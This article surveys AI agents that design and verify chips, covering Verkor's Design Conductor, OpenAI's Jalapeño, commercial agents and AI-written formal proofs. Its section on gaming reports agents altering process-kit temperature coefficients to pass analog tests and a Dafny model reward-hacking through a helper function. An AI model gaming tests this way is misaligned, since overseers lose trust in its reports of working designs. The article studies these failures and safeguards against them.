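The evidence about the silicon is better. Engineering samples run language models at the intended clock speed and power, and OpenAI says tests of the first chips confirmed the improvements its models had made. Shan and colleagues watched some of the benchmark runs in OpenAI's laboratory, but OpenAI supplied all the numbers, and Shan and colleagues did not run the full set. They also confirmed that models did as well on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, on Jalapeño as on Nvidia's chips. This test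 would expose a badly broken multiplier, but it could easily miss rare errors, because a language model can usually still solve a problem when a few of its billions of multiplications are slightly off.

A second version of the chip, called B0, was already in the factory in August. Shan and colleagues say it improves performance per watt by about 25 percent and makes programs easier to trace. They do not say whether it fixes any bugs. If the production chips are B0, Jalapeño will not count as a first-silicon success by Siemens EDA's definition, even though the first version works. OpenAI said in August that production qualification was still under way and that it planned to start deploying the chip by the end of the year.

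### A processor from a 219-word request

The startup Verkor has come closest to designing chips without engineers. Its system, Design Conductor, is an agent that uses commercial language models to write RTL, run design tools and correct its own mistakes. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes how the agent built a small RISC-V processor, VerCore, in 12 hours from a 219-word request.

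VerCore has a five-stage pipeline, so it works on up to five instructions at once. The agent checked it in several ways:

1. It wrote a design proposal and reviewed it. For the multiplier, a second copy of the agent traced seven situations tick by tick, such as a multiplication next to a branch.
2. It wrote a separate set of tests for each module.
3. It ran complete programs on a simulation of the processor and compared its registers and memory accesses with those of Spike, a widely used RISC-V simulator.
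4. It laid out the design and changed the RTL when signals arrived too late.

The third step caught a real bug. A program jumped from hexadecimal address 2008 to 2020. The processor had already fetched the instruction at 200c and should have discarded it, but the instruction ran and wrote to a register. The comparison with Spike showed the wrong write, and the agent traced it to the logic that clears the pipeline after a jump.

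Spike makes this a much stronger test than one in which the agent also decides the right answer, but the test covers only the programs the agent ran. Krishna and colleagues name two of them, the checksum program MD5 and the benchmark CoreMark. Their title calls VerCore "Linux-capable", but they do not report starting Linux on it. Ordinary programs also tend to repeat the same patterns, whereas it takes an unusual sequence of instructions to trigger bugs like the forwarding error Reid and colleagues found at Arm.

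VerCore is small enough to check with existing formal tools. Verkor has promised to publish the RTL, so an outsider could then connect it to riscv-formal and search for instruction sequences that the processor executes incorrectly. The paper reports no equivalence check, property proof or manufactured chip.

A factory could not make the chip from this layout because the agent used ASAP7, an academic design kit that imitates a 7-nanometre process but does not describe any particular factory's. Passing ASAP7's design rules is useful practice, but a real chip would need a new layout under a real factory's rules. The estimated clock speed of 1.48 GHz, below the requested 1.6 GHz, also applies only to this hypothetical process.

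Researchers at NYU Tandon designed a chip, QTcore-C1, through conversations with GPT-4 and had it fabricated. Fabrication shows that a chip's layout could be manufactured, but its RTL needs the same checks as any other.

### Tests of four larger designs

Two months later, *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) presented four designs from a new version of the agent: an adder for single-precision numbers, a core for AES encryption, an accelerator for language models called VerTQ, and an addition to an existing network switch. The addition lets the switch sum numbers from several computers, which is useful when many chips train one AI model together.

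| Design | Reference | Largest reported test |
|---|---|---|
| Adder | NumPy, a Python library | 918,000 sets of inputs |
| AES core | Python's cryptography library and official examples | About 100,000 random blocks, plus the examples |
| VerTQ | A Python version of the algorithm | All 36 layers of a small language model, with a context of 64 tokens |
| Network switch | Tests written by the agent | About 23,000 packets |

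The agent ran these tests itself, in simulation. It also prepared all four designs for FPGAs, but the paper doesn't report a run on a physical board, a formal check or a test by outsiders. Verkor used the FPGA software Vivado for these designs. If Vivado introduced an error after simulation, like those that Cosgrove and colleagues found, the error could have gone unnoticed.

Much of VerTQ's testing went into deciding which differences from the Python reference were errors. The agent used 16-bit numbers where it could to save space, so many results differed slightly from the reference. Most differences were reasonable trade-offs, but one came from a bug. The formula for exponentials was too inaccurate for some inputs, so the agent replaced it with a better one.

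The short context is a larger gap. Verkor had too few servers to simulate more than 64 tokens, while Krishna and colleagues mention 32,000 as a size they could test with better equipment. If VerTQ counted tokens with a seven-bit counter, for example, the count would return to 0 after 127. Nothing suggests that VerTQ has this bug, but a 64-token test could not have found it.

### What 918,000 tests can show

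The adder has the largest number of tests, and Krishna and colleagues say that the agent devoted most of its effort to them. The Pentium bug, which affected about 2.47 in 100 billion random single-precision divisions, gives an idea of how far such a number goes. If *p* is the share of inputs that trigger an error and *N* is the number of random tests, the chance of seeing the error at least once is:

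> 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ ≈ Np = 918,000 × 2.47 × 10⁻¹¹ ≈ 2.3 × 10⁻⁵

This is about 1 in 44,000. A 95 percent chance would take roughly 121 billion random tests, or 130,000 times as many.

If the adder passes 918,000 random tests without an error, an engineer can be 95 percent confident that it fails on fewer than about 3.3 in a million random inputs. The adder can start 896 million additions per second, according to Vivado's timing results, so an error rate of 3.3 in a million would produce almost 3,000 wrong results per second.

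All of this assumes that the tests are random, but Verkor's 918,000 tests include chosen corner cases, and the paper does not give their number. An adder might, for example, fail when it adds a number to its exact negative. A random pair has this form only about once in 4.3 billion, so 918,000 random tests would probably miss the bug, while a single chosen test could find it. Floating-point addition has many well-known corner cases, including ties in rounding and results that are almost zero. Verkor's adder also has no lookup table like the Pentium's, so the Pentium's error rate is useful only for comparison and does not predict how likely this adder is to be wrong.

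Chosen tests still depend on a person or model guessing where the errors are. A proof avoids this guesswork, and Pouarz and Agrawal's work at Arm shows that single-precision adders can be proved correct. For such a proof, Verkor would need a reference that follows the same simplified rules as its adder, which treats extremely small numbers as zero. Running the adder on a real FPGA would also help, because at full speed it could perform 121 billion additions in a little over two minutes, provided that a second, independently designed circuit checked the results at the same rate.

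The number of tests says little without knowledge of the circuit. The AES core had far fewer random tests than 918,000, but they are probably more convincing. AES replaces bytes with other bytes according to a fixed table, and this core contains 160 copies of the circuit that does so. A random block sends a random byte through each copy, so it has a 1 in 256 chance of reaching any particular entry. The chance that 100,000 random blocks all miss a wrong entry is:

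> (255/256)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹⁷⁰

A wrong byte will also change the output, because every later step of AES maps different inputs to different outputs. The Pentium's table had wrong entries, but its divisions hardly ever reached them. Random data does not exercise the part of the AES core that prepares the key, however, unless the tests also change the key, and the paper doesn't report how many keys the agent tried.

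### What the requests left out

Verkor's engineers found that VerCore's quality depended on one line of the request, which limited the processor to an average of 1.5 clock ticks per instruction. Given this limit, the agent added a counter to its tests and measured whether the processor met it. When the line was left out, the agent sometimes produced a processor that was significantly slower at branches and at passing results between instructions. The slower processors could still match Spike in every result, because Spike doesn't define how many ticks an instruction should take.

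*LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (Itoh and Kadomoto, 2026) describes a performance error that was harder to notice. At the University of Tokyo, Itoh and Kadomoto supervised agents that developed a simple core into one that executes instructions out of order. The agents checked each completed instruction against a Python model. The agents then tried a new branch predictor, which saved time in a benchmark with ten repetitions, but with 8,000 repetitions on a real FPGA board, the core needed almost 10 percent more clock cycles than before.

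It suddenly slowed down at repetition 238 and stayed slow. The cause was another predictor, which sets how long a read from memory should wait for earlier writes. After one read went ahead too soon, the predictor made it wait for the older writes. The read then never went ahead too soon again, so the predictor never received the signal that would have changed its setting. The read still returned the right value, so a check of results would not reveal the problem. The board produced its result more than three hours before the full simulation did.

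A model can also score higher on a benchmark by leaving features out. OpenAI asked its models to improve two small RISC-V cores, PicoRV32 and Ibex, and also to design replacements from a written specification. Under the scoring 郑 describes, a design received no points if it failed the functional check or was more than 16 times the size of the original. Otherwise, its score depended on its estimated clock speed and on how many instructions it completed per clock cycle. All five models scored higher when they started from the specification. But according to 凤凰网, OpenAI cautions that those designs could omit performance counters or some additional instructions, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better product.

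This scoring also rewards some timing leaks, because a multiplier that finishes early when an operand is 0 lets a core complete more instructions per tick. Ibex has a leakage contract proven by LeaVe, but the proof does not apply to a redesigned core, so someone would have to run it again for the new design.

The AES request is the clearest case, because an encryption circuit exists to protect secrets. Verkor's engineers wrote that "only throughput matters", not latency, power or area, and included no requirement about side channels. The finished core accepts a new block at every tick and sends it through a fixed series of steps, so its timing probably doesn't depend on the key. Its power consumption is a greater concern, because an attacker who can measure the power of an unprotected AES circuit can often work out the key. A common defence, called masking, splits each secret value into random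 parts, which takes extra area and a supply of random bits. An agent told to maximise throughput has no reason to add masking, and the paper doesn't mention any such defence. The core is meant for data centres, where power measurement is less of a concern, but someone might later reuse the same RTL in a smart card.

The request also leaves a more ordinary question open. It asks for AES in counter mode, which encrypts a counter and XORs the result with the message. Two messages must never use the same counter values with the same key. If *k* is the encrypted counter and two messages *m*₁ and *m*₂ both use it, an eavesdropper can combine the encrypted versions:

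> (m₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ k) = m₁ ⊕ m₂

If a counter value repeats under the same key, the key's protection cancels out. But Verkor's list of inputs has no separate entry for a counter, and the request does not specify who ensures that its values never repeat. The surrounding system may well do this. If the core started from the same value after every reset, it could encrypt every test block correctly and still be unsafe to use.

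More detail does not always prevent such gaps. Verkor's engineers gave the agent unusually precise instructions for the network switch, which should store the values from the first packet and add those from three more. They told the agent not to clear the old sums, because the first new packet would overwrite them. This is true only if the first packet is at least as long as the others, which the instructions do not require. If the first packet contains 100 values and the second contains 200, a switch that follows the instructions exactly will add the second packet's last 100 values to old sums from an earlier calculation. Krishna and colleagues do not say whether the finished switch does this. All four packets would probably have the same length in normal use, so ordinary tests wouldn't show the problem, and a proof that the switch follows the instructions would still succeed.

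### Commercial agents in late 2026

The large makers of design software now sell AI agents. *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026) reports that Autopilot consists of seven specialised agents that can work with a customer's own models and data. Synopsys planned to make it generally available by the end of 2026. Cadence launched a competing product, the ChipStack AI Super Agent, earlier that year. Cadence claims that it makes some design and verification work up to ten times more productive, though such figures depend heavily on the task.

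On September 30, Synopsys (2026) announced GPT-Synopsys, a model it is developing with OpenAI. Under the plan described in *OpenAI 同新思达成合作，共同开发 GPT-Synopsys 芯片设计模型* (杨, 2026), engineers will give agents a design goal. The agents will run Synopsys's tools, interpret the results, change the design and repeat the process until they have a verified result for the engineers to review. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman hopes to shorten projects by weeks or months. Some chip companies have begun early tests, but neither Synopsys nor OpenAI has published results that would show whether this is realistic.

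Synopsys's chief executive, Sassine Ghazi, says that the new model's output must still pass the company's conventional tools, according to 林 (2026) in *AI加速晶片開發*. Ghazi calls this step "sign-off", the industry's term for the final checks before tape-out. These checks normally include timing analysis, DRC, LVS, and equivalence checking between the RTL and the netlist.

A switch that adds leftover values to its sums could pass all of these checks, because the mistake would already be in the RTL. The engineers who approve the design would have to find it, and they may have less time to review each design as agents produce more of them. Krishna and colleagues already describe human review as their main bottleneck. The only remedy they have found is for engineers to think through the main requirements before the agent starts.

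## Whether AI-written specifications and proofs can narrow the gap

If engineers can't review designs as fast as agents produce them, AI systems could take over more of the checking too. The hopeful version of this idea is a short argument:

1. A formal checker gives the same verdict on a design whoever wrote it.
2. AI systems make specifications, properties and proofs cheap.
3. AI-designed chips could therefore end up better verified than chips designed by people.

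*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that few software engineers could use formal tools in the past and that verified software took enormous labour, but that coding agents may make proofs practical for much of the infrastructure AI runs on. It also cautions that proofs cannot eliminate every risk. Hickey (2026) goes further in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, arguing that one person can direct a fleet of AI agents safely only if a machine checks the agents' work.

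### What a pass means when a search proposes the design

The checker's verdict is indeed the same, but how much confidence a pass deserves depends on which designs people or models submit. Let *g* be the share of submitted designs that are correct and *m* the share of faulty designs that the check misses. Among the designs that pass, the share of correct ones is:

> g / (g + (1 − g)m)

If a test misses 5 percent of faulty designs and an engineer gets 90 percent of designs right, 99.4 percent of the designs that pass are correct. *Bridging the Semantic Gap from Natural Language Specifications to RTL* (Tan, Meng and Lyu, 2026) reports an experiment in which a model got only 5.6 percent of floating-point circuits right. With the same test, only 54 percent of the model's passing designs would be correct. The real figure may be higher, because many faulty designs are so broken that any test catches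 them. But a search that keeps the smallest passing design can lower it, since leaving out a function is an easy way to save area.

For an equivalence check, *m* is almost zero, so it hardly matters who proposed the circuit. Equivalence checking therefore suits systems like the one in *ARES* (2026), where an agent edits existing RTL, checks each version against the original, and keeps it only if a combined measure of power, area and delay improves. But a checker can have bugs that produce false proofs, like those Pardalos and colleagues found, and a search that tries thousands of versions is more likely to hit such a bug than an engineer who tries a few.

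In *GateTruth*, Bhadra (2026) put small faults into the reference designs of RTLLM, a widely used benchmark for AI-written RTL, to measure how many the benchmark's tests would catch. For 72 percent of the 46 designs Bhadra could test, the tests caught fewer than 95 percent of the faults. Three sets of tests caught none, and two of these accepted a design with an inverted output. A model's score on such a benchmark may therefore include designs that don't work.

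Bhadra's own benchmark had a related problem. The tests for ten of its tasks were too weak, and a revision brought them up to the 95 percent mark. It did so partly by excluding some faults from the calculation, so seven of the ten still fell short under a stricter count.

### Cases of gaming in circuit design

*Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026), which gives agents 50 transistor-level tasks, documents attempts to cheat in analog design. While reviewing the tasks, the benchmark's designers found attempts to alter the temperature coefficients in the process design kit, which describe how components behave as they warm up. Changing these coefficients can make a circuit look more stable without improving it. The designers then moved only the submitted circuit into a separate, protected environment for grading.

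Claude Fable 5, the best of the models tested, then met every electrical specification in 78 percent of its attempts. A circuit that passes can still be impractical to build, because the benchmark does not fully restrict component values, the number of parallel transistors or area. In one failed attempt, GPT-5.6 Luna set the number of parallel transistors to 10,000 for each of two output transistors. That took the transistor model outside its valid range, and the simulator could not produce a result.

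A search can also exploit a gap in its score without cheating. Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *From Seed to BLOOM*, used agents based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to improve BOOM, the open-source processor. At first, the score counted only instructions per clock tick. One design completed 74 percent more of them than the original, but its slowest path was 2.5 times as long. Its overall speed relative to the original was therefore:

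> 1.74 / 2.5 ≈ 0.70

The supposedly improved processor would have been 30 percent slower. After Cui and colleagues added clock speed to the score, the agents produced BLOOM, which ran a standard set of benchmarks 2.34 times as fast as the original. This figure uses estimated clock speeds for SkyWater's 130-nanometre process. The agents could not use data from a more modern 16-nanometre process because it was confidential. In that process, BLOOM's slowest path was about 14 percent longer than the original's, which reduces the speed-up to roughly 1.6 times. *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (2026) warns of similar gaps between design stages. For example, a legal placement of the gates does not prove that the chip will meet its speed, power and area targets once the wires are in place.

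The agents could not access or change the environment that tested BLOOM. The tests included short programs for individual instructions and, at the end, benchmarks with more than 30 trillion instructions. This is a strong test of ordinary computing, but many errata in finished processors involve configuration registers, power states or virtual machines, which such benchmarks exercise much less. The benchmarks also check only results and speed, so they would not reveal a new timing leak. The agents changed the branch predictor and added prefetchers, which load data before a program requests it. Both kinds of change can affect what a processor leaks.

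Other evidence is more reassuring. *Is Agentic AI Ready for Real-World Hardware Engineering?* (2026) audited 749 successful repairs by commercial agents and found no confirmed case of an agent gaming the tests to pass. If the audit recognised every case, the rate of gaming among successful repairs is below 0.40 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The agents could not edit the checker or its scripts.

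Gaming can be hard to recognise, though. An agent may tailor its RTL to the tests it has seen, and *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (2026) says existing benchmarks for such agents generally cannot detect this. It recommends giving agents feedback from some tests and reserving others for the final score. There seems to be no published case of an AI system getting a faulty digital circuit past a formal equivalence check by exploiting a bug in the checker.

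Software has a close parallel. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a model trained to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. Some specifications contained a helper function that already computed the answer. The model called this function instead of writing the intended algorithm and received the full reward. The verifier correctly accepted these programs because they satisfied their specifications.

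*CLOSER-Bench* (2026) shows how many safeguards a fair test of a hardware agent can need. It rebuilds every design with untouched scripts, varies the test conditions and runs an equivalence check, DRC and LVS. It also looks for paths without timing constraints, because an agent could otherwise hide a slow path from the timing report. These safeguards block known tricks, but they cannot supply a requirement that everyone forgot to specify.

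### How well AI systems write assertions and proofs

AI systems can safely guess inductive invariants, because a solver rejects the wrong guesses. In *Large Lemma Miners* (2025), language models suggest lemmas, and a formal tool looks for a subset that forms a valid proof by induction. At least one version of the method succeeded on 90 percent of the tasks, including some that leading formal tools could not solve. The aim is to find proofs that hold for any number of bits, so one proof could cover both the 8-bit and 64-bit versions of a design.

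Assertions are riskier, because no solver can check whether an assertion expresses what the customer wants. Mashnoor, Kamali and Azar tested ProofLoop on 192 designs in *From Language to Logic* (2026). The system lets a language model look up signals in the design, write assertions and revise them up to three times using feedback from a commercial formal tool. With the fairly small model Qwen3.5-35B, the tool proved 82.0 percent of the assertions, compared with 43.2 percent when the model had no such help.

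This score counts an assertion as correct if the design satisfies it. That is reasonable for a benchmark with correct designs, but dangerous for a new design. If an adder ignores its incoming carry, an assertion that correctly includes the carry fails. ProofLoop then prompts the model to fix the assertion, and a version that describes the faulty adder would pass. In the experiment, the model was better at repairing syntax errors than at changing assertions that the tool had disproved. Only 20 of the 101 specifications with disproved assertions fully recovered.

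Mutation, which means putting deliberate faults into a design, can expose assertions that are too weak. *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification* (Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis, June 2026) describes a system that adds 20 such faults per round. GPT 5.4 writes the initial assertions, and a language model strengthens them using the faults they missed. If the assertions catch fewer than 85 percent of the valid faults, another round begins.

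On six of seven designs, the assertions eventually caught between 90 and 100 percent of the faults. On the seventh, a controller for SDRAM, a common type of memory, the rate stayed at 36.8 percent. Some of the faults in that design changed timing settings, and their effects did not appear within the number of clock ticks that the proof covered, so better assertions could not have caught them within that limit. Some of the faults missed in other designs were harmless, such as edits to code that was switched off.

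The system reads the RTL before writing its first assertions, and it creates deliberate faults by modifying that same RTL. An assertion that copies a bug in the design can therefore still score well.

AI systems can also work with theorem provers. *Rtl2lean* (Lyu, Dong and colleagues, July 2026) translates SystemVerilog into Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. It represents a design as a function that takes the current state and inputs and returns the next state. When a proof gets stuck, a language model proposes intermediate lemmas. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, accepts a lemma only if it has a valid proof.

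For six small designs, including a filter and a keyboard controller, the system produced 403 theorems, and Lean accepted all of them. Only 45 are high-level properties. The rest are building blocks, some of which give little information about the design. One type states that the same state and inputs always lead to the same result, which is true of any function, including one that describes a faulty circuit. The theorems apply to the chip only if the system translated the SystemVerilog correctly.

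### Using assertions before the design exists

In a November 2026 paper, Tan, Meng and Lyu use assertions to clarify a request before a model writes any RTL. Their method, Layered Formal Guidance, works as follows:

1. A language model turns the request into assertions.
2. It translates the assertions back into plain-language requirements and adds them to the request.
3. It writes the RTL from the longer text.
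4. A formal tool checks the RTL against the assertions. If one fails, the system decides whether to correct the RTL, the text or the assertion.

Unlike ProofLoop, this method can conclude that the design is wrong. The final score also comes from an independent reference instead of the model's own assertions. These are the shares of correct designs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for parts of a floating-point unit and of OR1200, an open-source processor:

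| What the model worked with | Floating-point unit | OR1200 |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | 5.6% | 12.2% |
| Original request and one round of corrections | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| Longer request | 11.1% | 29.3% |
| Longer request and one round of corrections | 22.2% | 40.2% |

The floating-point benchmark has nine tasks with ten designs each, so the number of correct designs rose from 5 to 20 out of 90. Corrections helped much more after the model had clarified the request, which suggests that missing requirements caused many of the failures, but most designs were wrong even with both steps.

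These success rates probably understate what AI can do in late 2026, because Qwen3.5-35B, GPT 5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are all weaker than the best current models. Comparable hardware-proof benchmark results for the best models do not seem to have appeared yet.

### A chip with partial proofs

Hickey's project gives a better idea of what stronger agents can do when an expert directs them. For five weeks in the summer of 2026, Hickey directed a small group of Claude agents on evenings and weekends, using consumer subscriptions. The agents wrote a compiler and a program that runs several tasks at once, and they designed a chip with a RISC-V core and a network switch. No human wrote RTL or reviewed a proof. Hickey submitted the design to Tiny Tapeout, which manufactures many small designs together, and expects the chip in May 2027.

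Lean covers only part of the chip. In the version submitted on August 10, 288 of the 902 flip-flops (32 percent) came from circuit descriptions that Lean had checked, and the other 614 came from RTL that agents had written directly. The links from the Lean descriptions to the Verilog and on to the netlist rely on SAT-based equivalence checks, because Lean had no general way to import Verilog. The checkers for the whole chain gave conflicting results twice before the agents resolved the differences.

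The same project produced more than 320,000 lines of Lean in 37 days, mostly about number theory. Hickey reports that no incorrect proof entered the record. The system caught other errors, in a list numbered up to 256, including claims that were too broad and theorems whose statements had technical mistakes. Hickey concludes that errors now occur mainly in the statements and designs, so people should spend their time there.

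The project does not establish how much verification now costs. Hickey's team of agents calculated how much the proofs had added to the cost, but the ratio changed by a factor of 52 in a second run, and Hickey withdrew the figure the same day. In one of the three runs, the cost of verification was within the old range of 10 to 100 times the cost of the work itself. Hickey is a specialist in formal methods, so a typical chip designer might need much longer.

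### One misreading in three documents

Suppose a customer asks for an integer divider for a RISC-V processor but doesn't mention division by zero. The AI system assumes the answer should be 0, as on a 64-bit Arm processor. It writes RTL that returns 0, a specification that defines the result as 0, and an assertion that requires 0. The proof succeeds, and mutation testing finds no weakness because changing the 0 in the RTL makes the assertion fail. But the divider is wrong, because RISC-V requires a quotient whose bits are all 1.

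Zheng and colleagues argue that assertions, tests and proofs can pass every available tool's checks without capturing what the designers intended. A formal tool can check an assertion's syntax and whether the design satisfies it, but not whether the assertion means the same as the English requirement.

If two readers each misread a sentence 5 percent of the time, independently, both will be wrong in only 0.25 percent of cases. If one model writes both the design and the specification, it may misread the sentence the same way both times, so both can be wrong in up to 5 percent of cases. Incomplete descriptions leave room for such mistakes. In the benchmark with 749 successful repairs, an independent judge found that 26.5 percent of 102 sampled task descriptions lacked key details.

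A model may misread a request differently each time, so comparing several of its designs can help engineers find gaps in the request. Tan, Meng and Lyu had a model write ten designs for each of five RTLLM tasks. The designs written from the original text showed between four and nine different behaviours per task. With the added requirements and one round of corrections, all ten designs for each task behaved alike and passed the official tests.

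Agreement among the designs is useful only if the added requirements are right. If one requirement is wrong, all ten designs may share the mistake, and the engineer will no longer see the differences that could have revealed it. It would be safer to compare the designs before adding requirements. An equivalence checker could find an input on which two designs differ, such as a division by zero, and the engineer could ask the customer which answer is right.

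### Independent references

One remedy is to have a different person or AI system write the specification without seeing the design. Reid's second specification of an Arm architecture showed that this can expose errors. But two authors working from the same incomplete request can leave out the same case, and two AI models may have learned the same wrong assumption from similar training data.

Rewarding a model whenever its specification passes would make this worse. *SpecRL* (2026), which trains models to write specifications for software, gives no reward for specifications that are always true or for attempts that add assumptions or change the program. If always-true specifications earned a reward, a model could learn that they score better than useful ones the verifier cannot prove.

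People can also review the specification, especially if it is as short as Reid's. In Hickey's method, agents restate each theorem in simpler terms, and Lean proves that the original theorem implies the simpler version. A reader who understands the simpler version therefore can't overestimate what the agents have proved. Before any design work, the agents also ask the human about gaps and contradictions in the written goal.

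A reviewer still has to notice what a specification leaves out. A short specification of the divider might state the usual two properties of the quotient and remainder for every divisor except 0. This is correct, but a reviewer can easily read it without asking what happens when the divisor is 0.

AI explanations may help reviewers understand a failed proof, but they need checking too. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to explain eight failures, only three explanations were fully accurate. Better instructions raised the number to at least six.

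For processors, a published ISA model is a better reference than anything the design system writes for itself. RISC-V's official Sail model defines the result of dividing by zero, so comparing the divider with it would reveal the error. Many companies use the model and may find its mistakes. However, it leaves some choices to designers and does not cover timing leaks, power management or the rest of the chip. AI accelerators and network switches often have no public specification of this kind. Verkor's language-model accelerator, for instance, had only a Python program as its reference.

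Certificates protect strongly against false proofs, including those from an AI system, but a certificate for the faulty divider would correctly confirm that it returns 0. Engineers also have to make sure that the proof is about the real RTL, and even Granite depends on a translation program being correct.

Engineers could combine these remedies for a RISC-V core by comparing the design with the official ISA model, adding a leakage contract, checking the proofs with independent programs, and reviewing the remaining requirements themselves. An AI-designed core checked this way could be better verified than most human-designed cores. There is much less reason for optimism about a custom chip whose only reference is a prompt and the AI system's interpretation of it.

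### Irving's prediction for 2027

In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving predicted that major chips will be formally verified by 2027. Whether he is right depends on what counts as "formally verified". Equivalence checking between RTL and netlist is already routine for custom chips, and Intel used proofs as the main check on the Core i7's execution engine in 2009. But nobody has published a proof that a large commercial out-of-order processor follows its entire ISA for runs of any length. Proving that such a processor also leaks no information beyond what its contract allows would be harder still.

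The prediction is worth taking seriously. A company could apply AI systems to the RTL of an existing chip without waiting for a new design. Much of the work at Intel and Arm was slow because it needed experts, whereas agents can work on many such tasks at once. Designers also usually have reasons to believe their processors work, and AI systems may be able to turn those reasons into invariants.

The schedule still looks optimistic for complete processors. About 13 months remain until the end of 2027, and the methods for checking leakage contracts do not yet scale to complex commercial cores. Writing proofs faster will not be enough if the solvers run out of time or memory. Engineers would also have to specify exceptions, memory management, interrupts and the other parts that a proof of individual instructions leaves out.

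Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether the prediction has come true. A convincing announcement would identify the RTL version, the properties and the assumptions, and include certificates that others can check. If AI systems wrote the specification, the announcement would also have to identify its reviewers and the independent reference they used.
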